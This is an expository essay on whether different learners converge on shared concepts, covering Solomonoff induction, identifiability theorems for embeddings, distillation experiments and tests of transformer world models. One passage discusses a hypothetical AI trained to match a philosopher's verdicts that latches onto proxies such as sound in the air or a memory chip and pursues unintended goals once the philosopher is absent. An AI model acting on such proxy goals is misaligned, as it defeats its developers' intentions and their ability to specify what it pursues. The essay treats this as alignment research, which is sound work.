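The method considers every program that a fixed general-purpose computer U can run. It keeps the programs whose output begins with the data so far and gives each a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, write the total weight behind a data string x as

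M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs with 1 as their next output. The weights come from coin flips. Someone who fed random bits to U would enter a particular 20-bit program with probability 2^(−20), so M(x) is the chance that random input produces output beginning with x.

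Suppose only three programs still fit the data, with lengths of 20, 23 and 25 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 4 : 1. If the shortest predicts that the next bit is 1 and the others predict 0, the method gives a 1 a probability of 32/37, or 86%. If the bit turns out to be 0, the shortest program no longer fits the data, and the 23-bit program has 80% of the remaining weight.

Solomonoff proved that the method learns quickly. If the data come from any source μ whose probabilities a computer can calculate, then

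Σ_t E[ Σ_a (M(a | x_<t) − μ(a | x_<t))² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

Here x_<t is the data before step t, a runs over the possible next symbols, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source. The right side doesn't grow with the amount of data. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error is at most 693. A prediction that is ten percentage points off adds 0.02 to the total, so on average at most about 35,000 predictions can be that bad.

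The limit is tighter for a source without randomness. If the true program has N bits, the method can give the actual next bit less than even odds at most N times. Each such error removes more than half of the remaining weight, but the total starts at 1 and the true program's weight of 2^(−N) is never removed. Neither limit restricts when the errors occur, so some may come very late.

### Why nobody can run it

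Some programs run forever without producing another bit, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. Running more programs for longer gives an estimate that rises towards M(x), but we can't tell how far below M(x) it still is. A prediction is approximated by the ratio of two such estimates, and Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that a later approximation can be worse than an earlier one.

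An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that a cleverer algorithm can't solve this. Suppose a computer program could learn to predict every computable sequence. Someone could then build a sequence by running the program at each step and choosing a next bit that it gives at most a 50% probability. This sequence is computable because the program is, but the program never learns to predict it.

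Grau-Moya and colleagues also define a computable version, which includes only programs up to a length L and stops each after s steps. With L = 100 and s = 1,000, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs, and a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need 80 million years to run them all. Each extra bit of length doubles the time. Like Block's conversation machine, this predictor is only theoretical.

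### A mixture of ontologies

Suppose the data are the neighbours' reports of overnight rain. One surviving program may contain a variable for rain, while another just stores how often the neighbours agree. The method averages their predictions, so it has no single ontology, and each program has its own variables. Choosing the program with the most weight doesn't show which ontology is right, because data never change the ratio of weights between two programs that always make the same predictions.

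The heaviest program may also be far from human concepts. For data from a camera in a park, it might compute the history of the universe from the laws of physics, locate the camera in that history, and output what reaches the lens. It would have no variable for trees. Picking out one cubic metre and one second in the observable universe takes only about 330 bits, or about 41 typed characters. If chance events shaped the Earth, the program would also have to specify which history occurred, which could take far more bits. But a program with a variable for trees would also need many facts about the Earth, so it is not obvious which program would be shorter.

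Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers a program that simulates physics, just as it covers an agent that stores the raw data. But an engineer may have to run the program and compute the natural latent from its output, in which case she learns no more than she would from the camera itself.

### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the universal machine U. On a machine with a built-in instruction for drawing trees, a program that uses trees is short. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator program. If the translator takes c bits, program lengths differ by at most c bits and weights by a factor of at most 2^c. When c is 1,000, that factor is enough to reverse most rankings on a modest amount of data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that for sequences of any fixed length, the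 weights can be distributed in any way.

If the data come from a computable source, the effect of the choice of universal machine on predictions fades, because the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 on every such machine. But Sterkenburg points out that for any two such predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other.

The choice of universal machine can affect a Solomonoff inductor's ontology no matter how much data the inductor receives. If a program that uses trees and a program that uses particles always make identical predictions, the machine alone determines which has more weight. Two inductors with different machines could therefore make all the same predictions while their highest-weighted programs use entirely different variables.

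Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing the machine based on what the learner can already access. Their inductor can consult a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the web, and what a program looks up there doesn't count toward its length. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the store lacks. If the store included human writing, a program could refer to human concepts in very few bits. Inductors might then converge on those concepts, but they would do so because they share the store rather than because of the structure of the world.

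### A box of gas, measured in bits

Wentworth's standard example of natural abstraction is a gas in a closed box, so it is a good test of whether short programs use such abstractions. The calculation below is an original illustration with round figures, not a published result.

Suppose a gauge records the pressure in a one-litre box of air for a day, to three digits. Three programs reproduce the readings:

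| Program | Length in bits | Steps for one day | Length + log₂(steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature model | 500 | 10^6 | 520 |
| Molecule simulator with a rule for the starting state | 10,500 | 10^39 | 10,630 |
| Molecule simulator with the starting state written out | 10^24 | 10^39 | 10^24 |

Both simulators contain the laws of motion, which take 10,000 bits. The box holds about 10^22 molecules, and the position and velocity of each take about 100 bits to write down, which gives the 10^24 bits in the last row. A short rule, such as one that scatters the molecules pseudo-randomly, can replace this list because nearly every arrangement with the same energy gives the same readings.

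On these data, the temperature model is 10,000 bits shorter than the better simulator, so it has 2^10,000 times the weight. The simulator with the rule also contains part of the natural abstraction. Its rule has to set the total energy, since the wrong energy would produce the wrong pressure, so one of the gas's natural summaries appears in the program as an explicit number.

More detailed data don't necessarily favour simulation. Suppose a sensor records the impacts of single molecules at a billion bits a second. The temperature model has to treat these bits as random. A simulator could predict them, but only from the actual arrangement of the molecules, and the sensor would need 30 million years to produce as many bits as it takes to write down that arrangement. Even that is an underestimate, because the gas is chaotic and predicting each further collision requires more digits of the starting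 state. The simulator overtakes the temperature model quickly only if a short rule produced the *actual* arrangement, in which case it makes up for its extra length after 10,000 bits, or a hundred-thousandth of a second.

Broader data weaken the case for the temperature model more. Suppose the data also cover phenomena such as sound, boiling and crystals, and each needs its own 500-bit model. Twenty-one such models are together as long as one simulator, so with 22 or more the simulator is shorter. If the models can share parts, it takes more of them to exceed the simulator's length, but a predictor of the whole physical world has to cover far more than 22 phenomena. So for broad data, program length alone may well favour microphysics, provided that the starting conditions also have a short description. A program that computed everything forward from the early universe wouldn't need a number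 for the energy in the box.

### A price on running time

Program length ignores how long a program runs. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity adds the logarithm of the running time:

cost(p) = ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)

where t(p) is the number of steps. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which Grau-Moya and colleagues list among the approximations to Solomonoff induction, also gives slow programs less weight. In a simple variant, the weight is 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p), which amounts to the same price as Levin's.

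Each molecule in the box has up to ten billion collisions a second. At 100 steps per collision, simulating one day takes 10^39 steps, or about 30 trillion years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. But the base-2 logarithm of 10^39 is about 130, which raises the simulator's total in the last column of the table by just over 1%. The simulator still overtakes the separate models at the 22nd phenomenon, so a logarithmic penalty on steps is far too small to restore the natural abstractions. A hard limit on the number of steps does exclude the simulator, and real computers have such limits.

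These figures also bear on Wentworth's claim that a system without natural abstractions needs exponentially more computation, exponentially more data, or both. The claim about computation is too strong for classical molecules, which behave like tiny billiard balls. Simulating twice as much gas takes about twice as many steps, which is impractical at this scale but not exponential. For quantum particles, exact methods that work for any system roughly double the work on an ordinary computer with each added particle. Simulating 10^22 particles this way takes at least 2^(10^22) steps, for which Levin's measure adds 10^22 bits, cancelling any saving in program length. Wentworth's own example was a simulation at the quantum level, so "exponentially" is fair there, though a quantum computer could avoid most of this growth.

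The claim about data is weaker, at least for an ideal inductor. Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error grows in proportion to the length of the true source's program, so an extra 10,000 bits raises it by only about 6,900. An exponential need for data would have to come from how a limited learner searches for its model, which the theorem doesn't cover. Brute-force search is infeasible with or without abstractions, since it takes around 2^500 attempts to find the temperature model and around 2^10,500 to find the simulator.

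Wentworth's argument doesn't need the exponential, since almost any realistic compute budget rules out simulating every molecule. But a learner within that budget doesn't have to use temperature. Many other models would take between a million and 10^39 steps, such as one that divides the box into a million cells and tracks some unfamiliar mixture of quantities in each.

### A predictor built on quantum fields

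In June 2024, Wentworth guessed in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to use ontologies that are alien to humans, at least where it matters. Commenters on the post discussed an extreme case, an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic objects of particle physics. Such an AI would predict people by simulating the matter they are made of, without any variable for "person".

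Suppose the developers want the system to act as a wise philosopher would approve. They can't find the philosopher among the field values, so they reward the system whenever its outputs match his verdicts. During training, his verdicts match several physical quantities, including the sound waves in the air in front of him and the contents of the memory chip that stores his answers. A system that predicts any of these earns the full reward. When the philosopher goes home, the air carries other sounds, and a system that was tracking the air pursues something nobody intended. Tests on held-out examples wouldn't reveal the problem if the examples came from the same room and chip.

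Critics in the discussion replied that a system this powerful could simulate the philosopher at any time and report what he would say. They added that it would be well practiced at reading words out of a field simulation, because it has to do so for every sentence it predicts. Defenders of the argument accepted that the system could do this, but worried that its goal is expressed in its own variables. Once there is no real philosopher to predict, "what he would approve" has to refer to an imagined one, and training never determined which one.

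One critic expected that training on huge amounts of English would produce a solid translation between the system's variables and English. This is reasonable, since the system has to write English. The critic also expected a preference for simplicity to make those variables more like an English speaker's, but that depends on what counts as simple. In the gas example, a preference for short programs favoured microphysics once the data were broad enough.

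Another comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* points out that people describe themselves in terms of their "values", and that these descriptions affect their behaviour even when inaccurate. The concept would therefore be useful to a smart system for predicting people too. This is a good argument about predictors with limited computing power. A full field simulation wouldn't need a separate variable for the concept, because simulating people's brains would already reproduce its effects.

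The critics also argued that the trouble comes from near-omniscience rather than from alien concepts. They are right that a system with ordinary concepts could make the same mistake, for instance by aiming at whatever the recording contains. But the ontology affects which mistakes are likely. If the system describes the world in terms of fields, it can specify a patch of air with a few coordinates, but specifying "the philosopher's judgement" takes a long account of which arrangements of matter count as him and as judging. In human terms, the judgement is easier to specify. A system that prefers short descriptions would therefore tend to aim wrongly at the patch of air if it used fields, and correctly at the judgement if it used human concepts.

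The defenders offered such a system as a worst case and conceded that nobody could run it. Like Solomonoff induction, it therefore counts against the every-learner reading but doesn't refute the bounded-learner reading. Both are stronger counterexamples than a lookup table because they generalise to new cases. Solomonoff induction also shows that a preference for short explanations doesn't guarantee shared concepts, so anyone who expects simplicity to make learners converge has to specify which machine runs the programs and how heavily running time counts against them. Nothing in the definition of Solomonoff induction prevents the shortest program for real camera data from computing microphysics, but nobody has shown that it would.

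### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained the networks to predict the output in sequences of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, but all the networks did worse on sequences from longer programs. Transformers trained this way also improved slightly on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

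These networks can't have learned to simulate a gas from such data, because at 100 steps per collision, a program in the training set could compute only ten collisions. It is less clear whether they inherit the mixture of ontologies. In a separate experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues used simpler sources, in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, because a computer can calculate the ideal mixture for them exactly. The largest transformer matched the mixture's predictions on sequences of the training length, but failed on sequences four times as long. The experiment compared only predictions, and a network could match the mixture's predictions by running many models side by side or by keeping a few running counts, which would be very different ontologies.

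Researchers also dispute whether ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training amounts to an implicit search for short programs that generate the training text. It defines an approximate prior from a subset of all programs and proves that this prior never exceeds M(x). That inequality alone is weak evidence, since it would hold for any subset, even a single program. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that training a network to make its data probable doesn't introduce a mixture over programs. It argues that the generator of random programs supplied the algorithmic structure in the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues. Ebtekar and colleagues are more sympathetic to the comparison but call the evidence preliminary.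 They also mention a 2026 extension by Cowsik and colleagues, in which the program generator evolves along with the network.

A network that imitates a Solomonoff inductor very well on average can still fail badly in particular environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose total loss over a sequence is, on average, at most η bits above the ideal. Its extra squared error is at most η · ln 2 in a weighted average over all environments, but it can be on the order of η · 2^K in a single environment whose shortest program has K bits.

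For example, an environment might always begin with a string to which the ideal predictor gives a probability of one in a billion. Replacing the next million predictions after that string with coin flips adds at most 0.001 bits of loss on average, because the string almost never occurs, but in that environment a million predictions in a row are worthless. Two networks could therefore both come within 0.001 bits of the ideal and still disagree completely in some rare environment. Li and Teng's remedy is to give rare but important kinds of environment a fixed share of the training data. The limit on the average error across those environments then depends on their share of the data rather than on their original rarity.

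## Models with nearly equal predictions and different representations

A network that imitates a Solomonoff inductor can make errors in rare environments because those environments add almost nothing to its average loss. Similarly, two networks can disagree about outputs that almost never occur, because this has almost no effect on their loss, and the disagreement allows them to represent the same inputs in very different ways. If their predictions are exactly equal, a theorem rules out such large differences in representation for a family of models that includes language models.

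### When equal predictions fix the representation

The theorem is about *identifiability*, the extent to which a model's outputs fix its internal representation. It covers models that turn each input x into a list of M numbers, the *embedding* f(x), and store another list of M numbers, the *unembedding* g(y), for each possible output y. The model scores an output by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This inner product is the output's *logit*, and the probabilities follow from the logits:

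p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

f(x) and g(y) can be pictured as arrows. An output y scores highly if its arrow, g(y), is long and points the same way as the input's arrow, f(x). In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the last layer's activations, and the outputs are tokens. Many image classifiers have the same form, with class labels as outputs.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, present a version of a theorem that Roeder, Metz and Kingma, among others, had proved earlier. Suppose two models give the same probability to every output for every input, and the first satisfies a *diversity condition*. Then there is an invertible M × M matrix A such that

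f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x

The diversity condition requires both the embeddings and the unembeddings to vary in all M directions, which takes at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 769 required. An image classifier with 512 dimensions and ten classes can't satisfy the condition. The differences between its ten unembeddings span at most nine directions, so its embeddings could take any values in the other 503 without changing a prediction.

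The proof uses the fact that the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between two outputs. Suppose M = 2 and the outputs are cat, dog and horse. In the first model, the log-odds of cat against dog are the first entry of the embedding, and those of horse against dog are the second. In the second model, with embedding (a, b), the same log-odds are a + b and a − b. If the two models give the same odds for every picture, the first model's embedding must always be (a + b, a − b). The general proof has M such equations, and the diversity condition guarantees that they have exactly one solution.

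The two agents who predicted the neighbours' rain reports also agreed exactly, yet only one had a variable for rain. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that both models compute their predictions through the same last step. It places no condition on how they compute the embeddings, so it covers even a table that stores an embedding for every possible text. It therefore applies to every learner in its family, but like the theorem on natural latents, it assumes exact agreement.

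### Two clock faces

The usual measure of near agreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_y p(y | x) · log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) )

averaged over the inputs. If the data come from the first model, the divergence is the extra loss of the second, so training on those data lowers exactly this number. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings are far from being linear transformations of each other. In their proof, all unembeddings in the first model have the same length. The second model has the same unembedding vectors but assigns them to the labels in a different order. Each input's embedding changes so that it keeps its length and its angle to the unembedding of its most likely label. They then lengthen the unembeddings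 in both models while keeping the embeddings fixed.

An invented example with six labels shows what happens. Picture the unembeddings as the hands of a clock:

| Hour | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | truck |
| 4 | horse | horse |
| 6 | ship | ship |
| 8 | truck | dog |
| 10 | car | car |

Each photograph's embedding has length 1 and points straight at the correct label, so a dog's photograph points to 2 in the first model and to 8 in the second. If the hands have length 10, both models give the correct label a probability of 98.7% and differ only in how they divide the rest among the wrong labels. For a cat's photograph, the first model gives dog a higher probability than truck, and the second does the opposite. With equal numbers of all six kinds of photograph, the KL divergence between the models' predictions is 0.089 nats. Increasing the hands'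 length to 20 raises the probability of the correct label to 99.99% in both models and reduces the divergence to 0.0012 nats.

The embeddings haven't moved. In the first model, a straight line separates the animals (at 12, 2 and 4 o'clock) from the vehicles (at 6, 8 and 10). In the second, animals and vehicles alternate around the clock, so no straight line can separate them. An invertible linear map turns a separating line into a separating line, so no such map can relate the two models.

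The divergence shrinks because it weights each disagreement by the label's probability. As the hands grow, the disagreement about the odds of an unlikely label grows in proportion to their length, but the label's probability falls exponentially. In a simulation of such pairs, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, and the divergence dropped from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. Their measure of similarity was the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two sets of embeddings, and it never exceeded 0.001. The two clocks' embeddings are more similar, with a mean correlation of 0.67 at any length.

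As a corollary, if every distinct input in a training set has only one label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss while their embeddings remain far from linearly equivalent.

Text is less clear-cut, because the same words can continue in several ways. A good language model has to give each plausible next token roughly the right probability, which fixes the odds among those tokens. But if only five tokens are plausible, their odds give four equations for the 768 unknown coordinates of GPT-2 small's embedding. The embedding only has to keep the other tokens' scores low. A token that is implausible in one context may be plausible in another, so a model that predicts well across many contexts has less freedom than this count suggests. The theorem doesn't establish how much less.

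### Retrained classifiers

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, several times with an embedding of only two numbers so that they could plot the results. In every run, pictures of the same class formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were always neighbours, but others changed places between runs. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses.

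These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The rearrangement resembles the one in the proof. However, the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions were not nearly equal despite the similar losses. A loss of 1.19 is also rather poor, equivalent to always giving the correct class a probability of 30%, and two numbers are very few for representing ten classes.

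In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues varied the width of the network. For each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, they trained twenty networks from different random starts to classify random points in a plane, where each label covered one slice of a circle and the opposite slice. They kept the networks with an accuracy above 90%. With six labels, 16 of the narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest passed. Wider networks were more similar to each other, both in their predictions (by a stricter measure than KL divergence) and in their embeddings, and their results varied less. This design fits the typical-learner reading well, but the task is a toy one, and the results for narrow networks show that the details of the procedure matter.

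### Distances that count unlikely labels

The stricter measure puts the two models' log-probabilities for each label on a common scale and calculates how much the gap between them varies from input to input. For each input, it also calculates how much the gap varies from label to label. The distance is the largest of these results, apart from two small correction terms, so a label that occurs once in a billion cases counts as much as the most common one. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where a dissimilarity of 0 means they are linearly equivalent.

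The guarantee is informative only if 2Mε is below 1. For two-dimensional embeddings, the distance has to be below 0.25, but the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. With 768 dimensions, the distance would have to be below 0.00065.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace this measure with a simpler one. They shift each model's logits so that they add up to zero for every input, and call the results u(x) and u′(x). The distance is then given by

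d² = E ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

On the two clocks, this distance doubles from 16 to 33 when the hands grow from 10 to 20, while the KL divergence falls by a factor of more than 70. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (M · μ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of the M directions they use. With M = 10 and μ = 1, a squared distance of 1 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. The proof applies to the last layer only and assumes that both embeddings have the same number of dimensions, though the networks below that layer can differ completely. A further theorem is about concepts. If someone can read a concept from the first model's embeddings with a linear classifier, then a linear classifier can also read it from the second model's, with an error that is at most proportional to d².

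They also ask what a small KL divergence can guarantee if no model ever gives an output a probability below some τ. In that case,

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With ten classes and τ = 0.01, the bound multiplies the KL divergence by about 8,500. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes this factor at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 nats would then allow a squared distance of 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ can't be much improved, so a low loss alone can't give a useful guarantee of this kind for language models.

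### Students that lose a concept

The difference between the two distances matters for *distillation*, in which engineers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes. Each picture also had one of 33 attributes, such as a crest of a certain colour, and the teachers learned to recognise both. The students saw only the teacher's probabilities or logits for the classes. Each figure is an average over five teachers with five students each:

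| Network | Correct class | Correct attribute, by linear classifier | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would identify the attribute 3% of the time, so the KL student's ten-number embedding had lost almost all linearly decodable information about it, even though the student classified birds slightly better than its teacher. Testing only bird classification would not have revealed this loss.

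The experiment doesn't isolate the effect in the theorem, though. On the bird pictures and on an artificial data set, the students trained on logits were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise that divergence. Part of the difference may therefore come from how well each kind of training worked. The attribute may also still be present elsewhere in the KL students, since all the networks built on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. Nielsen and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

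### Earlier layers and the causes of the data

These theorems don't cover the middle layers of a network, which interpretability researchers often study. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to these layers. It also separates two properties that earlier work tended to treat as one. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if every retraining reproduces it, up to some simple transformation. It is *structurally* identifiable if it also matches the variables that produced the data.

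Their main theorem assumes that the network's outputs are the same after every retraining and that the layer's activations fill a region without gaps or dents. The later layers must also keep different activations apart, and must not stretch or shrink small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. Then the activations of two retrained networks match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

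c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the region and c depends only on the number of dimensions. For three dimensions, c is about 18.8. The bound is then smaller than the region itself only if L is below 0.0014, so the later layers may change distances by no more than about 0.14%. The requirement to keep activations apart is also demanding, because a classifier or language model has good reason to discard details that don't affect its output.

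The extension to language models seems to have a gap as well. The theorem assumes that retraining reproduces the outputs exactly, but Nelson and colleagues take the final embedding as the output, and equal predictions fix this only up to a linear map. If the later layers passed their input on unchanged, L would be zero and the theorem would imply a match up to rotation, but one network could still stretch its embeddings and compensate in the unembeddings. Using the centred logits as the output would avoid the problem, since equal predictions fix those exactly.

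The measurements are more encouraging than the bound. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits. The compressed versions matched better between the two networks when the reconstructing half distorted distances less. They also compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The best linear map between their representations left an average error of 13% of the diameter, compared with 22% for the best reordering of units. For two ResNet-18 classifiers, the figures were 18% and 38%. A linear map therefore accounts for much of the difference between retrained networks, but the remaining error isn't negligible.

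The structural identifiability result also assumes that the true variables are statistically independent and don't follow a bell curve, and that the process that turns them into data roughly preserves distances. For example, when a white square slides across a black image, each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so distances between images reflect distances between positions. If an autoencoder perfectly reconstructs data that meets these assumptions, its compressed version contains the true variables up to a small error, and independent component analysis, a standard method, can separate them.

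This is close to Wentworth's idea that the world itself determines the concepts, but the assumptions exclude his examples, because a tree's height and thickness are strongly correlated and no useful summary of a gas reconstructs the positions of all its molecules.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make a similar argument for text. They assume that hidden discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. If a model's predictions match the true distribution, and if the text almost determines the concepts, then under some further conditions its last-layer representation is approximately

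f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket lists the log-probabilities of every combination of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts already have about a million combinations, so a matrix that reduces them to 768 numbers must discard a great deal. The formula explains why linear classifiers can often find concepts in language models. It doesn't explain why the concepts should be human ones, because Liu and colleagues assume from the start that human-interpretable concepts generate the text.

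These results on what stays the same when a model is retrained all assume that training reaches the best possible predictions exactly. Nelson and colleagues point out that this requires every token to have some chance of coming next in every context. If a label never occurs for some input, a model can always lower its loss by pushing that label's probability closer to zero, so no best model exists. The clock hands keep growing in this situation.

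### The same concepts in a different arrangement

A limit on memory and time excludes large lookup tables and Solomonoff inductors, but not the clocks. The second model has as many dimensions as the first and hands of the same length, and a network could turn one into the other with a few extra operations. If "translates" means "is related by a linear map" and accuracy means low loss, both the every-learner and the bounded-learner readings are false for this family of models. The typical-learner reading is not refuted, because an existence proof doesn't show how often such failures occur.

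But a translation between models need not be linear. One can translate between the clocks by checking which label a photograph's arrow points to and moving the arrow to that label's place on the other clock. Both models distinguish the same six kinds of thing and differ only in which kinds each places next to each other. A measure that compares each photograph's nearest neighbours might find no difference, since those are usually photographs of the same kind. This may be why, as Nielsen and colleagues note, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" found only limited convergence with standard linear measures and more with one based on nearest neighbours.

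A non-linear translation between the models isn't guaranteed to exist either. Suppose the first model's clock places every dog exactly at 2, while the second model's clock spreads dogs over a few degrees around 8 according to their size. With hands of length 20, shifting a photograph of a dog by five degrees adds only about 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence for that photograph. The second model represents the dog's size and the first doesn't, so no function of the first model's embedding can recover it. Near-equal predictions can force two models to share concepts that substantially affect those predictions, but a concept that matters to people may have almost no effect on them.

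## Trained networks that predict well with unfamiliar internal structure

Lookup tables, Solomonoff inductors and rearranged clock faces are invented examples, so a defender of the typical-learner reading can ignore them until ordinary training produces something similar. Several groups have looked for such cases in networks trained on simple tasks, such as giving directions in Manhattan or predicting the orbit of a planet. People understand these tasks completely, so a researcher can check whether an accurate network has the concepts a person would use.

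A network that predicts well may lack familiar internal structure because its training data were narrow or because the network was weak. In either case, broader training should remove the difference. But the difference might also persist or even grow as predictors improve, which would be much worse for convergence claims.

### Directions without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions between intersections in Manhattan. Each training example had a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. For new pairs of start and destination, all three gave valid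 routes 96–99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The same roads lead on from an intersection however a driver reached it. So Vafa and colleagues took pairs of routes to the same intersection, on trips with the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. A continuation counted as allowed if the network assigned each turn in it a probability above 1%. For pairs of different places, they took the continuations possible from only one of the two and measured what share the network allowed from that place but not from the other. They also tested detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one about one time in ten.

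| Training routes | Same place: same continuations allowed | Different places: continuations distinguished | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest after random changes | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The next turn that each of the three networks predicted as most likely was almost always legal, but this is a weak test. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up until near the end.

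Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted each network's directions. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the rate the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's mistakes.

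The turns these networks choose depend on details of the route that no longer matter, so the networks lack a compact abstraction of place, at least for this task. A linear classifier could still identify the current intersection from the last layer in 91–99% of cases. An engineer looking for a "location" variable would find one, and might wrongly assume that the network relied on it alone.

The scoring is somewhat unfair to the two networks trained on shortest routes. Their training justifies giving a low probability to turns that are legal but inefficient, yet doing so lowers their score for distinguishing places. This doesn't explain failures on pairs of routes to the same place, because the shortest way onward doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. But that test's 1% threshold is harsh, because a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure.

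Narrow training data explain much of the result. The random-walk network was larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had far more data (4.7 billion tokens against 120 million), so scale could explain its advantage. But the network trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route network, yet did no better than the latter. Variety therefore seems to have mattered more than quantity. The pattern was the same for the board game Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed the tests, while one trained on synthetic games did well and handled forced random moves.

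Variety removed only part of the difference. The random-walk network completed nearly every trip with detours, so it predicts well even on this wider range, but in half of the pairs of routes that lead to the same place, it still failed to match the two routes.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on eight language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it allowed the same further statements only 21% of the time. The best model on this measure, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, reached 53%. Narrow data can't easily explain this, since language models train on very broad text. Limited capability might explain it, because all eight models date from 2024 or earlier. The test measures only answers, so it can't show whether the models had a suitable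 internal variable and failed to use it.

### Planets without Newton's law

A second study by some of the same researchers, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examines a case where the right concept is a famous equation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts each planet will stay where it is.

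Newton's law gives the force between the sun and a planet as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had discovered this law would need only a little extra training to predict forces. They gave it that training and then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. A simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample.

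This test depends on information that the original task hardly required. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network could predict positions perfectly without representing it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the extra training. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but its formula, m₁ divided by e^r, was wrong too.

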